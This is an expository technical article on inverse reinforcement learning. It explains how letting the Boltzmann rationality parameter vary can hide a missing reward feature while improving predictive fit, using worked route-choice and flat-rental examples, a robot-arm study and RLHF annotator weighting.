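# How flexible rationality models absorb reward misspecification while improving fit

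## How values are inferred from imperfect choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what someone wants from what they do. It starts from behaviour and searches for the reward, a numerical score for outcomes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s as dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how the two fields arrived at almost the same equations. The largest published application they know of is Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes.

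People choose imperfectly. They misjudge distances, follow habits, and sometimes take a wrong turn. Inferring their values from their choices therefore requires both a reward, which represents what they value, and a rationality model, a rule that turns the reward into probabilities for each choice, including mistaken ones.

### From a bicycle ride to a likelihood

When a woman cycles home from work, each junction is a state, and each turning she could take there is an action. The reward is a score for each action in each state, such as minus one point per minute of riding. Her policy is the probability that she takes each turning at each junction.

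Her turns depend on the action value Q(s, a), which is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the expected reward for the rest of the ride. The immediate reward alone can't explain them, because a fast street may lead into a traffic jam. Many models also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The standard rationality model is Boltzmann choice. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

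P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all the actions b available in that state. The inverse temperature β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 she picks turnings at random, and as β grows she chooses the best one more reliably. The probabilities depend only on differences in value. Suppose the main road gets her home in 20 minutes and the canal path in 24. If each extra minute lowers the value by one point, the gap is four points, so she takes the main road about 73% of the time with β = 0.25 and about 98% with β = 1.

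The noise in this formula means different things depending on how the formula is derived. Economists derive it by giving each option a random bonus that the chooser sees and the analyst doesn't. On that reading, the cyclist never errs, and the noise is reward that nobody recorded. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) instead derives the formula for someone who settles for an option that is good enough on average, with a lower β for laxer standards. The usual model in economics also assumes that the bonuses average out to zero and are independent from one choice to the next. A reason that pushes the cyclist's choices in the same direction every day fits neither assumption.

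Versions of the model also differ in how they calculate Q, the value of an action. One version calculates it as if the person will choose perfectly from the next step on. Another, called maximum causal entropy, takes into account that the person's later choices will also be partly random. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with a traveller who might miss a connection, and so has reason to prefer a slower direct train to a slightly faster route with changes.

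Given a rationality model, fitting the reward is a statistical exercise. If choices are independent once the action values are fixed, which is the assumption in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the log-likelihood of the observed choices is a sum over them:

log L = Σ_t [ β·Q(s_t, a_t) − log Σ_b exp(β·Q(s_t, b)) ]

Analysts usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features such as minutes, hills and traffic, and adjust the weights to maximize log L. For maximum causal entropy models, Rawat and Rust give the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, as the observed feature totals minus the totals the model predicts. Suppose the cyclist takes the main road on 73 rides out of 100, so her average ride is 21.1 minutes. A model with zero weight on minutes predicts 22, so fitting lowers that weight below zero until the predicted average is also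 21.1. At the optimum, the predicted and observed averages match for every feature in the sum, but not necessarily for features left out of it.

A Bayesian analyst multiplies the same likelihood by a prior over rewards to get a posterior distribution over rewards, rather than the single best estimate that maximum likelihood gives. The same method applies to many kinds of feedback, which Jeon and colleagues treat as Boltzmann choices from a set of options. For a demonstration, the set is every path the person could have taken; for a comparison, it is the two items shown; for someone hitting a robot's off switch, it is "switch off" or "do nothing". Comparisons matter in practice because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, learns its reward from people's choices between pairs of outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*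 (2026) notes that the standard approach to RLHF treats β as a fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

### Why some rationality model is unavoidable

Inferring people's values from their choices requires an assumption about rationality, because different values can lead to the same choices. A cyclist who keeps taking the slow canal path may love canals. She may also believe, wrongly, that the main road is closed, or she may give in each evening to a pleasant first stretch that she regrets by the end. Each explanation combines a different reward with a different way of acting on it, but all of them fit the same rides. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) includes false beliefs and this sort of short-sightedness in the inference, and reports that a few observed actions are often not enough to identify one set of preferences.

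Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward weights. They consider their construction contrived, probably rightly, because the behaviour departs from the model at exactly the data points the analyst sees. They also show that, under a condition on how smoothly choice probabilities respond to the reward weights, the expected error in the weights is at most proportional to the error in the human model.

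The natural response is to make the rationality model more flexible, and researchers have done so in three main ways:

- A learned temperature. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes treating the noise level as known as a common convention, and proposes estimating it from data instead.
- State-dependent noise, where β or the whole error distribution varies with the situation. The motive, as *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) puts it, is that the mismatch between plain Boltzmann choice and real people holds back robots that work alongside them.
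- A learned planner. A planner is a function from a reward and an environment to behaviour, and here the analyst fits that function to data too, biases and all. With no further assumptions this runs into an impossibility theorem that, as Skalse and Abate recount, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018.

### Ambiguity that does no harm

Suppose an analyst has unlimited data, and the person really does follow Boltzmann choice with a known β. The reward is still not pinned down. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what is missing. With ten junctions and three turnings at each, the reward has 30 unknown numbers. The choice probabilities at each junction sum to one, so they supply only 20 independent facts. Ten numbers stay free, one per junction. Their theorem, for the maximum causal entropy version, describes every reward that produces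 a given policy π:

r(s, a) = (1/β)·log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and v can be any function of the state. Setting v to zero and β to one gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust use this reward as their cautionary example because it fits the behaviour perfectly but is generally not the true reward.

The freedom in v is a case of what reinforcement learning researchers call potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. For example, with no discounting, shaping could give the cyclist five points when she reaches the bridge and take them back when she leaves it, adding zero to the total reward for the ride. Shaping lowers the action value of every option in state s by the same Φ(s). Boltzmann choice depends only on differences between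 these values, so the choice probabilities don't change.

Skalse and Abate proved that Boltzmann choices with a known β determine the reward up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave its expected reward unchanged. Two rewards that differ only in these ways rank all policies in the same order in the given environment, so the ambiguity doesn't affect which policy is best there.

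If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, because multiplying the reward by any positive number and dividing β by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The cyclist's 73% fits one point per minute with β = 0.25 as well as a quarter of a point per minute with β = 1. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in competitive games. An analyst who fixes β at the wrong value recovers the true reward times a constant, which is the person's true β divided by the assumed one (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). This rescaling also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

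This tolerance depends on β being a single number. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β to capture how carefully a person attends to it, and finds a basic identifiability problem. A person's choices can look much the same whether she hardly cares about a feature or cares about it but attends to it carelessly, and confusing the two distorts the inferred trade-offs between features.

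Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much error in the rationality model the Boltzmann method tolerates. If the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, the method tolerates only a wrong β. If it only has to get the best policies right, the method tolerates any person who takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. Both results allow the reward to be any function of state, action and next state, whereas a reward built from a handful of features is more restricted. They also apply only to the environment that produced the data. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, then for any observed policy there are two rewards that both fit the old behaviour but lie as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. A changed discount factor has the same effect in all but trivial environments.

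### A missing feature, and two ways to look for it

Reward misspecification means that none of the rewards under consideration matches the person's values, typically because nobody thought to include a relevant feature. More data of the same kind can't fix this, since the correct reward isn't among the candidates.

A neighbour dislikes long rides as much as the first cyclist does, but she would ride up to eight minutes longer for a quiet route. Riding home from work, she chooses between the noisy main road (20 minutes) and the quiet canal path (24 minutes). From the gym, she chooses between two equally noisy streets, one of them four minutes quicker. With β = 0.25, she takes the canal path on 146 of 200 rides from work and the quicker street on 73 of 100 rides from the gym. An analyst who records only minutes sees her pick the longer option 173 times out of 300. The weight on minutes that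 best fits these choices therefore favours longer rides, and the inferred reward ranks the slower street as her best way home from the gym. Shaping or rescaling this reward cannot recover hers, because the two rank policies differently.

An analyst may not notice that the reward is wrong from held-out likelihood, the probability that a fitted model gives to choices not used to fit it. This is usually reported as an average logarithm per choice. On new rides in the same proportions, the minutes-only model scores about −0.68, slightly better than coin-tossing at −0.69, while a model with the true reward scores −0.58. But an analyst who never considered noise as a feature would not have the −0.58 score for comparison. Real applications report similar measures of predictive accuracy. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues fitted a reward to taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat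 and Rust, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out paths. That result is good evidence that the model can predict where Pittsburgh drivers will go, but much weaker evidence that it explains why they choose those routes.

A posterior predictive check tests a model without comparing it to another model. The analyst draws rewards and noise levels from the posterior, simulates a set of choices from each draw, and compares some summary of the simulated choices with the same summary of the real ones. If the real value falls far outside the simulated range, some part of the model is wrong, though not necessarily the reward.

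Whether the analyst notices a misfit depends on which summary of the rides is compared. The neighbour's average riding time will match because the fitting procedure forces it to. Splitting the rides by starting point reveals the problem. The simulations put her on the slower street for about 58 of the 100 rides from the gym, but she took it 27 times. The error could lie in the reward or in the rationality model. Adding quietness to the reward would fix it. Giving each starting point its own β would also bring the predictions closer at both, but it would absorb the reward error and leave the weight on minutes with the wrong sign.

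## When a rationality model absorbs a wrong reward

The neighbour's rides, fitted with a separate β for each starting point, are a case of absorption. To define it exactly, take a set of candidate rewards and two rationality models, where the richer model includes the simpler one as a special case. (Separate βs include a single β, because they may all be equal.) The richer model absorbs a reward error when three conditions hold:

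1. No candidate reward matches the person's values, even after harmless changes such as rescaling.
2. Fitting with the richer rationality model gives a higher held-out likelihood than fitting with the simpler one.
3. The reward fitted alongside the richer model still ranks some options in the wrong order. These may be options that never appear in the data, since people usually want a reward in order to choose among new ones.

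The conditions don't prove that the reward error caused the whole improvement, because a person's noise may really vary too. In a simulation, the analyst knows the true reward, so they can add it to the candidates and fit both rationality models again. If the richer model no longer fits better, its earlier gain came entirely from absorbing the reward error.

### Two routes to the station

A traveller walks to the station in the morning and home in the evening, equally often. She can cut through a park or go round by the streets. The park saves eight minutes, and each minute is worth a quarter of a point to her, so on time alone the park is 2 points better. In the morning only time matters. In the evening the park is unlit, which lowers its value to her by 1.5 points, so it is only 0.5 points better. Her choices follow a Boltzmann model with β = 1, so she takes the park on 88% of mornings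 and 62% of evenings.

The analyst records minutes but not lighting, so uses a reward difference of 2 on every trip. Fitting the value of a minute as well wouldn't help, because that would multiply both differences by the same factor.

Loss here is the negative average held-out log-likelihood in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so lower is better and a coin flip scores 0.693. Predictions from the true reward have a loss of 0.514. The time-only reward with one β must predict the same probability on both trips. Its best compromise is 75%, which takes a β of 0.554 and gives a loss of 0.561. With a separate β for each trip, the analyst estimates 1 for the morning and 0.25 for the evening. Since 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, the evening prediction is now exactly right, and the loss falls to 0.514, the same as with the true reward.

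Unlimited data of this kind cannot separate the second fit from the truth. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a general version of this for choices between pairs. If each pair may have its own β, any reward that ranks the more popular option higher in every pair fits perfectly. The required β for each pair is the log-odds of the choice divided by the reward gap. More choices don't help, because the likelihood depends only on the product of β and the gap.

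A 62–38 split can therefore mean that two options are close in value, or that they differ a lot but people often miss the difference. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and worries mainly about reward models for language models that treat hidden differences as small. The analyst of the park trips makes the opposite mistake, treating a small difference as a large one that the traveller often overlooks.

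Transport researchers fit models with this kind of freedom. In *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015) let the noise scale differ from one road link to the next. They wanted to relax the standard model's restriction that the relative odds of two routes can't depend on what other routes exist.

A lower β misrepresents the missing lighting. Noise can stand for reward that nobody recorded, as it does for drivers' routes in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues, 2021). But under the usual assumptions, a β of 0.25 means that the unrecorded reasons are four times as large in the evening as in the morning and still average out to zero. Here they are no more variable in the evening, and one of them, the dark, always counts against the park.

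### Closest in predictions, not in values

Maximum likelihood selects the pair of reward and rationality model whose predicted choices are closest to the data. With a large sample, the loss of a reward r combined with a rationality model m is

loss(r, m) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the person's actual choice probabilities, and q is the probabilities that r and m predict. The entropy H(p) is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and it equals 0.514 for the two trips. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the extra loss from predicting q instead of p, and it is zero only when the two agree. For the time-only reward with one β, it is about 0.046. The true reward affects this formula only through the choices it produces.

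Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the corresponding result for the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann choice between two items. Fitting this model minimizes the average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. When the model can't produce people's actual preferences, the fit converges to the nearest probabilities it can produce.

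A richer rationality model adds more possible predictions, so the best fit can't get worse. The reward need not improve as well, and a worse reward can even fit better than a more accurate one. Suppose another analyst includes lighting but underestimates it, at 1 point instead of 1.5. Her reward differences are 2 and 1, much closer to the truth than the time-only reward's 2 and 2. With a single β, her best loss is 0.524. The time-only reward with two βs has a loss of 0.514, so a comparison by likelihood favours the analyst who left lighting out.

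### The history of the worry

In 2017 the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans published a post on what goes wrong when inverse reinforcement learning uses a mistaken model of the person. They argued that an algorithm trained only to predict the actions in its data can easily infer the wrong values.

*Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt's earlier companion post, describes something very close to absorption. Shoppers want cold drinks on warm days, but the analyst has no record of the temperature. The fitted model may then attribute the effect to another variable that tracks temperature, or its estimates of what shoppers like may become less certain. The estimated values of the drinks may also move closer together, so that noise can more easily explain a change of choice. This last response flattens the reward itself, whereas in the park example the reward stays fixed and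 β falls. In a model where only the product of the two matters, both changes can produce the same predictions.

In a small simulation in the joint post, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last one. One model assumes that she acts optimally apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally does the work, the estimate jumps back to about where it began, because high noise now explains the whole sequence. A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and rewards too much weight, and it never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

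Alice's case shows how readily a free noise parameter accounts for whatever the rest of the model can't explain. Here, using it that way also discarded the evidence that Alice cared enough to finish. Her case isn't quite absorption as defined above, because the candidate rewards included the right one and what the model left out was a bias.

Steinhardt and Evans also imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her behavior correctly 99% of the time. A system that understands the goal could be right every day, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would make it less accurate than the first. If a shortcut to the goal opened up, the first system would wrongly predict that she would carry on with the boring work.

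### Overfitting, rescaling and real bias

The improvement in fit from absorption carries over to new data, whereas an overfitted model loses its advantage there because it has fitted chance patterns in its sample. On 1,000 new trips, split evenly between morning and evening, the time-only reward with two βs beats the version with one β by about 46 nats in total, roughly five times the spread expected from chance. Collecting more data only makes the estimate of the evening β more precise. Its standard error falls from about 0.03 after 1,000 evening trips to about 0.003 after 100,000, but the estimate still centres on 0.25.

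Steinhardt illustrates the contrast with a straight line fitted to a curve. Even with plenty of data, the best line depends on which part of the curve the data came from. The single β similarly depends on the mix of trips. If three-quarters of the traveller's trips were in the evening, it would fall from 0.554 to 0.393 even though she had not changed. An analyst might notice this drift and suspect the model. Using separate βs removes the drift, which also removes that reason to suspect the model.

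The analyst's reward differs from the traveller's by more than the harmless rescaling that comes with an unknown β. That rescaling multiplies every reward difference by the same factor, and no single factor turns the analyst's differences of 2 and 2 into the traveller's 2 and 0.5.

Real bias is much harder to tell apart from absorption. The traveller's brother walks the same routes and values his time exactly as she does. He doesn't mind the dark, but he leaves work tired and chooses his route home carelessly, with a β of 0.25. Like her, he takes the park on 88% of mornings and 62% of evenings. For him, the time-only reward with two βs is correct.

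So an analyst can have good reasons to free β. Noise varies between people. In an experiment that Xing reanalyses, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and the best judges' choices were six times as sensitive to the true difference as the worst judges'. Ignoring such variation can itself produce a wrong ranking. Xing gives an example with three items, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. People usually choose the better item in every pair, but they compare B with C far more attentively than the other pairs. A standard fit that ignores these differences in attention ranks B above A.

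Modelling a bias correctly can greatly improve reward inference. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates people with various biases and infers their rewards twice, once with the right model of the bias and once assuming Boltzmann choice with β = 10. The damage from assuming the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases. In one case, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because it can't see a distant one, but assuming Boltzmann choice implies that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

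*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lets β depend on context for the same reason. Comparisons that bias has probably distorted get a lower β, so they count for less when fitting the reward. This is appropriate for the brother's evenings but not for his sister's, because her evening trips carry the evidence about lighting. For the same prediction error, a choice made at β = 0.25 changes the reward weights only a quarter as much as one made at β = 1.

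Even the kind of bias is hard to identify from behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an analyst who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

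Steinhardt and Evans give the harder example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many hypothetical situations but may still be false. They conclude that telling addiction from preference takes insight into people that is hard to write down as a modelling assumption. That seems right for Bob but less clear for the traveller, whose dislike of the dark would show up if somebody lit the park.

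### A trip on which she usually avoids the park

The traveller also makes a late-night trip, as often as each of the others. The park feels much less safe at that hour, which lowers its true reward by 3 points, so the true difference is 2 − 3 = −1. She takes the park 27% of the time. The time-only reward still rates the park 2 points higher, so Boltzmann choice with any positive β predicts that she takes it more than half the time. If β can't be negative, the best fit for this trip is β = 0, which predicts that she takes the park half the time.

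| Trip | True difference | Takes the park | Time-only difference | Fitted β | Loss, true reward | Loss, time-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2 | 88% | 2 | 1 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Evening | 0.5 | 62% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Late night, β ≥ 0 | −1 | 27% | 2 | 0 | 0.582 | 0.693 |
| Late night, any β | −1 | 27% | 2 | −0.5 | 0.582 | 0.582 |

Averaged over the three trips, the true reward has a loss of 0.537, and the time-only reward with a single β has a loss of 0.677. Using separate βs of zero or more lowers the time-only loss to 0.574, closing about three-quarters of the gap. A bias model that can reverse choices closes the rest. With β = −0.5, it predicts log-odds of −0.5 × 2 = −1, which is the correct value.

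A negative β can make sense. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) assigns one to each expert whose choices systematically go against the learned reward, so that the method can learn from those choices by reversing them. But if β can take either sign, flipping the signs of the reward and every β leaves all the predictions unchanged. Shah and colleagues point out the same difficulty for learned planners, since a person who perfectly maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one who perfectly minimizes its negative.

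For the traveller, β = −0.5 means that she prefers to go through the park late at night but keeps acting against that preference. An assistant built to correct her supposed bias would send her through the park.

Parts of a fit other than the rationality model can also hide an error elsewhere. For example, a model could mistakenly explain the same trips by assuming that she doesn't know the park is open at that hour. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study errors about which options a person considered, such as assuming that a shopper who bought expensive peanuts had noticed the cheap packet when she hadn't. In their simulations the median loss from such errors was zero, but in the most extreme case the robot updated strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, list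 six reasons why a traveller might bypass a tolled road, including a school deadline, congestion and a gap in the GPS record, and note that an unrestricted reward can absorb all of them.

### A closed gate in the evening

People often infer rewards to answer questions that past behaviour can't settle directly. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and seldom varied the rate by much. Economists therefore estimated what car owners want and then simulated a lower tax. Tran and colleagues warn that a reward that reproduces current travel may still predict poorly when a toll is added or a road is closed.

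Suppose a gate in the park closes for repairs, and the detour adds four minutes to the park route, which lowers its reward by one point. The traveller's phone recommends routes using the time-only reward. In the morning it correctly recommends the park, which is still one point better. In the evening the time-only reward again puts the park ahead by one point, but her true difference is now 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the streets are better. She loses half a point each evening she follows the phone's advice. The fitted model also predicts that without the advice she would take the park on 56% of evenings, when she would really take it on 38%. The phone gives the same advice to her brother, whose past trips look exactly like hers, and for him it is correct.

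## One temperature for a dataset or a person

The simplest flexible rationality model has one β, learned from the data and applied to every choice. It multiplies all differences in value by the same number. If the action values are fixed, β can't change which option the model rates most likely. It can only push the probabilities towards an even split or away from one. (In the maximum causal entropy version, β also affects the action values, so a change in β can sometimes reorder actions.)

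A learned β often adds nothing to the model, because rescaling the reward weights has the same effect as changing β. β has its own meaning only when the scale of the reward is fixed in some other way, such as by requiring the weight vector to have length one.

In that case, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero shows what the best β does:

Σ_t Q(s_t, a_t) = Σ_t Σ_b P(b | s_t)·Q(s_t, b)

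The left side is the total assumed reward of the options the person chose. The right side is the total that the model predicts, which rises with β. A single β can therefore correct one summary of the data, which is how strongly the person tends to choose options with higher assumed reward. If the person's total is no higher than random choices would be expected to give, the best β is zero.

### How a missing feature turns into noise

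A tenant compares pairs of flats. In each pair, one flat is cheaper and one is sunny, and the cheaper flat is the sunny one in half the pairs. She values the lower rent at 2 points and sunlight at 2 points. With β = 1, she picks the cheaper flat 98% of the time when it is sunny and 50% of the time when it is dark, or 74% overall. An analyst who records only rent, and correctly values the saving at 2 points, estimates a β of 0.53. Leaving out sunlight nearly halves the estimate, even though cheaper and more expensive flats are equally likely to be sunny.

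If the analyst instead fixes β at 1 and estimates the value of the saving, that value shrinks by the same factor. Economists know this effect well. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) describes how people whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the model get small coefficients for everything inside it, and their choices look more random to the researcher.

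Fitting a single β improves the predictions only modestly here. With β fixed at 1, the rent-only reward has a loss of 0.645 nats per choice. The best β lowers this to 0.572, but the true reward would lower it to 0.392. A single β therefore closes a little under 30% of the gap, whereas a separate β for each trip closed the whole gap for the traveller who disliked the dark park.

A missing feature can also raise β. If the cheaper flats were always the sunny ones, the tenant would take them 98% of the time. The analyst would then estimate a β of 2, which would make the tenant look unusually careful about rent.

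### Reading a low β as a warning

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this side effect to detect misspecification. Their robot infers β together with the reward weights. If β is low for every candidate reward, they take this as a sign that no candidate explains the person's behavior. They fix the length of the weight vector at one so that β can be compared across candidates.

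They tested the idea on a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The candidate rewards combined three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. The inference covered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. Twelve people demonstrated the task by guiding the arm by hand, under different instructions:

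- Keep the cup away from the laptop. The robot had this feature, and ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β. For one good demonstration, the posterior peaked at the correct weights with β = 100. For all twelve together it peaked at the same weights with β near 1, because two people had passed too close to the laptop.
- Keep the cup away from your body. The robot lacked this feature. The posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights and settled on the lowest values of β.
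- Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position. Some people's paths now happened to avoid the laptop as well. From one of these, the robot inferred with a high β that the person cared about the laptop.
- Keep the cup close to the table. The robot had this feature, but its formula favours dropping to the table at once and staying there, and most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration looked noisy and gave no clear answer. All twelve together identified the right weights with a fairly high β.

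The warning worked when the missing feature was unrelated to the known ones. When it was correlated with one of them, a wrong reward came with a high β, as with the cheap, sunny flats. The table demonstrations caused something like a false alarm, because people's idea of a good path didn't match the formula.

In an earlier paper, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, had applied the idea to physical corrections, in which someone pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot has to respond at once, and inferring β and the weights jointly is too slow, so they estimate β from the push alone:

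β̂ = k / (2·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push, measured as torques on the arm's joints, and k is the number of dimensions of u. u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower and pushes straight down wastes little effort, so β̂ is high. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the cup happens to sink, a much gentler push would have lowered it just as far, so β̂ is low and the person probably wasn't trying to lower the cup.

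Another twelve people pushed the arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from them, or the angle of the cup. The researchers then calculated β̂ for each push several times, varying which features the robot's reward included. This design suits the question because the person's clumsiness stays the same while the completeness of the reward changes. β̂ was significantly higher when the reward included the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it didn't. The values for included features ranged widely, since some people push more efficiently than others.

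The researchers also used these measurements to convert β̂ into a probability that a push concerns a known feature, and the robot scales its learning by that probability. In a user study, twelve participants tried this method and a fixed-β method on four tasks in which the robot carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. In two of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that the participant had to correct. In those two tasks, the adaptive method finished significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less during learning. When the robot had the right feature, the two methods performed equally well.

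Participants reported less unintended learning with the adaptive method. They saw no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that ignores pushes meant to correct the cup's angle still doesn't account for the angle.

So a learned β can guard against errors in the reward as well as hide them. When β is low for every candidate reward, the posterior over rewards stays close to the prior, and the robot doesn't become confident in a wrong one. But the robot also discards evidence that the person wants something. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in collaborative tasks a robot could instead stop and ask for clarification, which seems a much better use of a low β when there is time to ask.

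### A careless person or an incomplete reward

Perhaps the biggest limitation, according to Bobu and colleagues, is that a robot may explain someone's behaviour fairly well with the wrong rewards, and so mistake misspecification for slight noise. The risk grows with the range of candidate rewards, because almost any single demonstration will fit some candidate. They recommend collecting large and varied data, so that no wrong candidate can fit all of it. They also acknowledge that one can't tell from a low β whether the set of rewards is wrong or people don't follow the Boltzmann model.

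It can't identify a careless person either. Suppose a second tenant cares only about rent but reads the listings carelessly, with a β of 0.53.

| | Wants low rent and sun, β = 1 | Wants low rent only, β = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the cheaper flat when it is sunny | 98% | 74% |
| Takes the cheaper flat when it is dark | 50% | 74% |
| Takes the cheaper flat overall | 74% | 74% |
| β estimated from rent alone | 0.53 | 0.53 |
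| Gives the same answer if shown the pair again | 73% | 62% |

An analyst with no record of sunlight can't calculate the first two rows, but she can measure the last one by showing each tenant the same pairs twice. The rent-only model with β = 0.53 predicts 62% agreement. With 200 repeated pairs, chance would move the result by only about three percentage points, so 73% agreement would show that something she hasn't recorded affects the first tenant's choices.

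*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes to score annotators similarly, by how consistent their answers are over time, under different framings and in different orders. This score would be fairer to the sun-loving tenant than β is. But people may remember their earlier answers, and a habit or bias can be as repeatable as a value. If the first tenant always preferred the flat at the top of the page, and the cheaper flat was at the top half the time, her choices would produce similar numbers. Changing the order would reveal that bias, but not one tied to the flats themselves.

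### Separate βs for people and kinds of feedback

Researchers can also estimate β separately for each source of data, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does for different kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons. Estimating β from real data led to better learned rewards than assuming a default value, even when people systematically departed from Boltzmann choice.

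One likely reason is that when β is too high, the model gives every mistake too much weight as evidence. With β = 10, a choice that is one point worse than the alternative is about 22,000 times less likely under the model, so a single slip can outweigh the other evidence for the correct reward. With β = 1, it is only 2.7 times less likely. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* also found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people act very suboptimally, even at the same β.

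When people share one reward but differ in β, β also determines how much each person's choices count. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives every worker a β between −1 and 1 and every item a score, then alternates between updating the βs and the scores, normalizing the scores to fix the scale. Each score update is a weighted least-squares problem. When items are close in value, a worker's comparisons are weighted in proportion to β², so a worker with β = 0.25 has one-sixteenth the weight of a worker with β = 1.

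This is what an analyst would want for careless workers. Shejole and colleagues test it on 250,249 judgments by 4,091 workers about which of two faces is older. The equal-weight Bradley–Terry model gives a ranking whose Kendall's tau with the people's real ages is 0.5754, where 1 is perfect agreement. Learning a β for each worker raises this only to 0.5795, probably because the creators of the dataset had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. The advantage is much larger when the researchers add simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce.

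Unlike age, many questions put to annotators have no right answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing her answers with a hidden true preference, which it infers from the annotators' conflicting answers. The method is meant for data with substantial disagreement, including on controversial or subjective topics, where an annotator may depart from the inferred preference because she has different values.

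Suppose the sun-loving tenant is pooled with nine careful tenants who care only about rent. Once the shared scores reflect what the majority wants, her β is about 0.53 and theirs is 1. On close pairs, she then has 3% of the total weight instead of the 10% she would have with equal weighting. She has less influence on the scores because the method models her wish for sunlight as carelessness.

### Noisier people or different tastes

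Giving each person their own reward as well as their own β may not solve this problem. Economists have tried random-coefficient models, which let the reward weights vary from person to person and estimate how they are distributed across the population. Some researchers added a random β for each person (economists call it scale) to try to separate differences in noise from differences in taste. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that choices alone can't separate the two.

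If β varies across a population, the products of β and the weights are all large for some people and all small for others, so they are correlated. They would also be correlated if everyone had the same β but the people who cared more about time also cared more about money.

Hess and Rose illustrate the consequences with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost. A standard model with the same weights and the same β for everyone gives an estimated value of 37.91 kroner for an hour of travel. Letting β vary between people raises the log-likelihood by 1,121, a very large improvement for one extra parameter, but it also lowers the estimate to 8.65 kroner.

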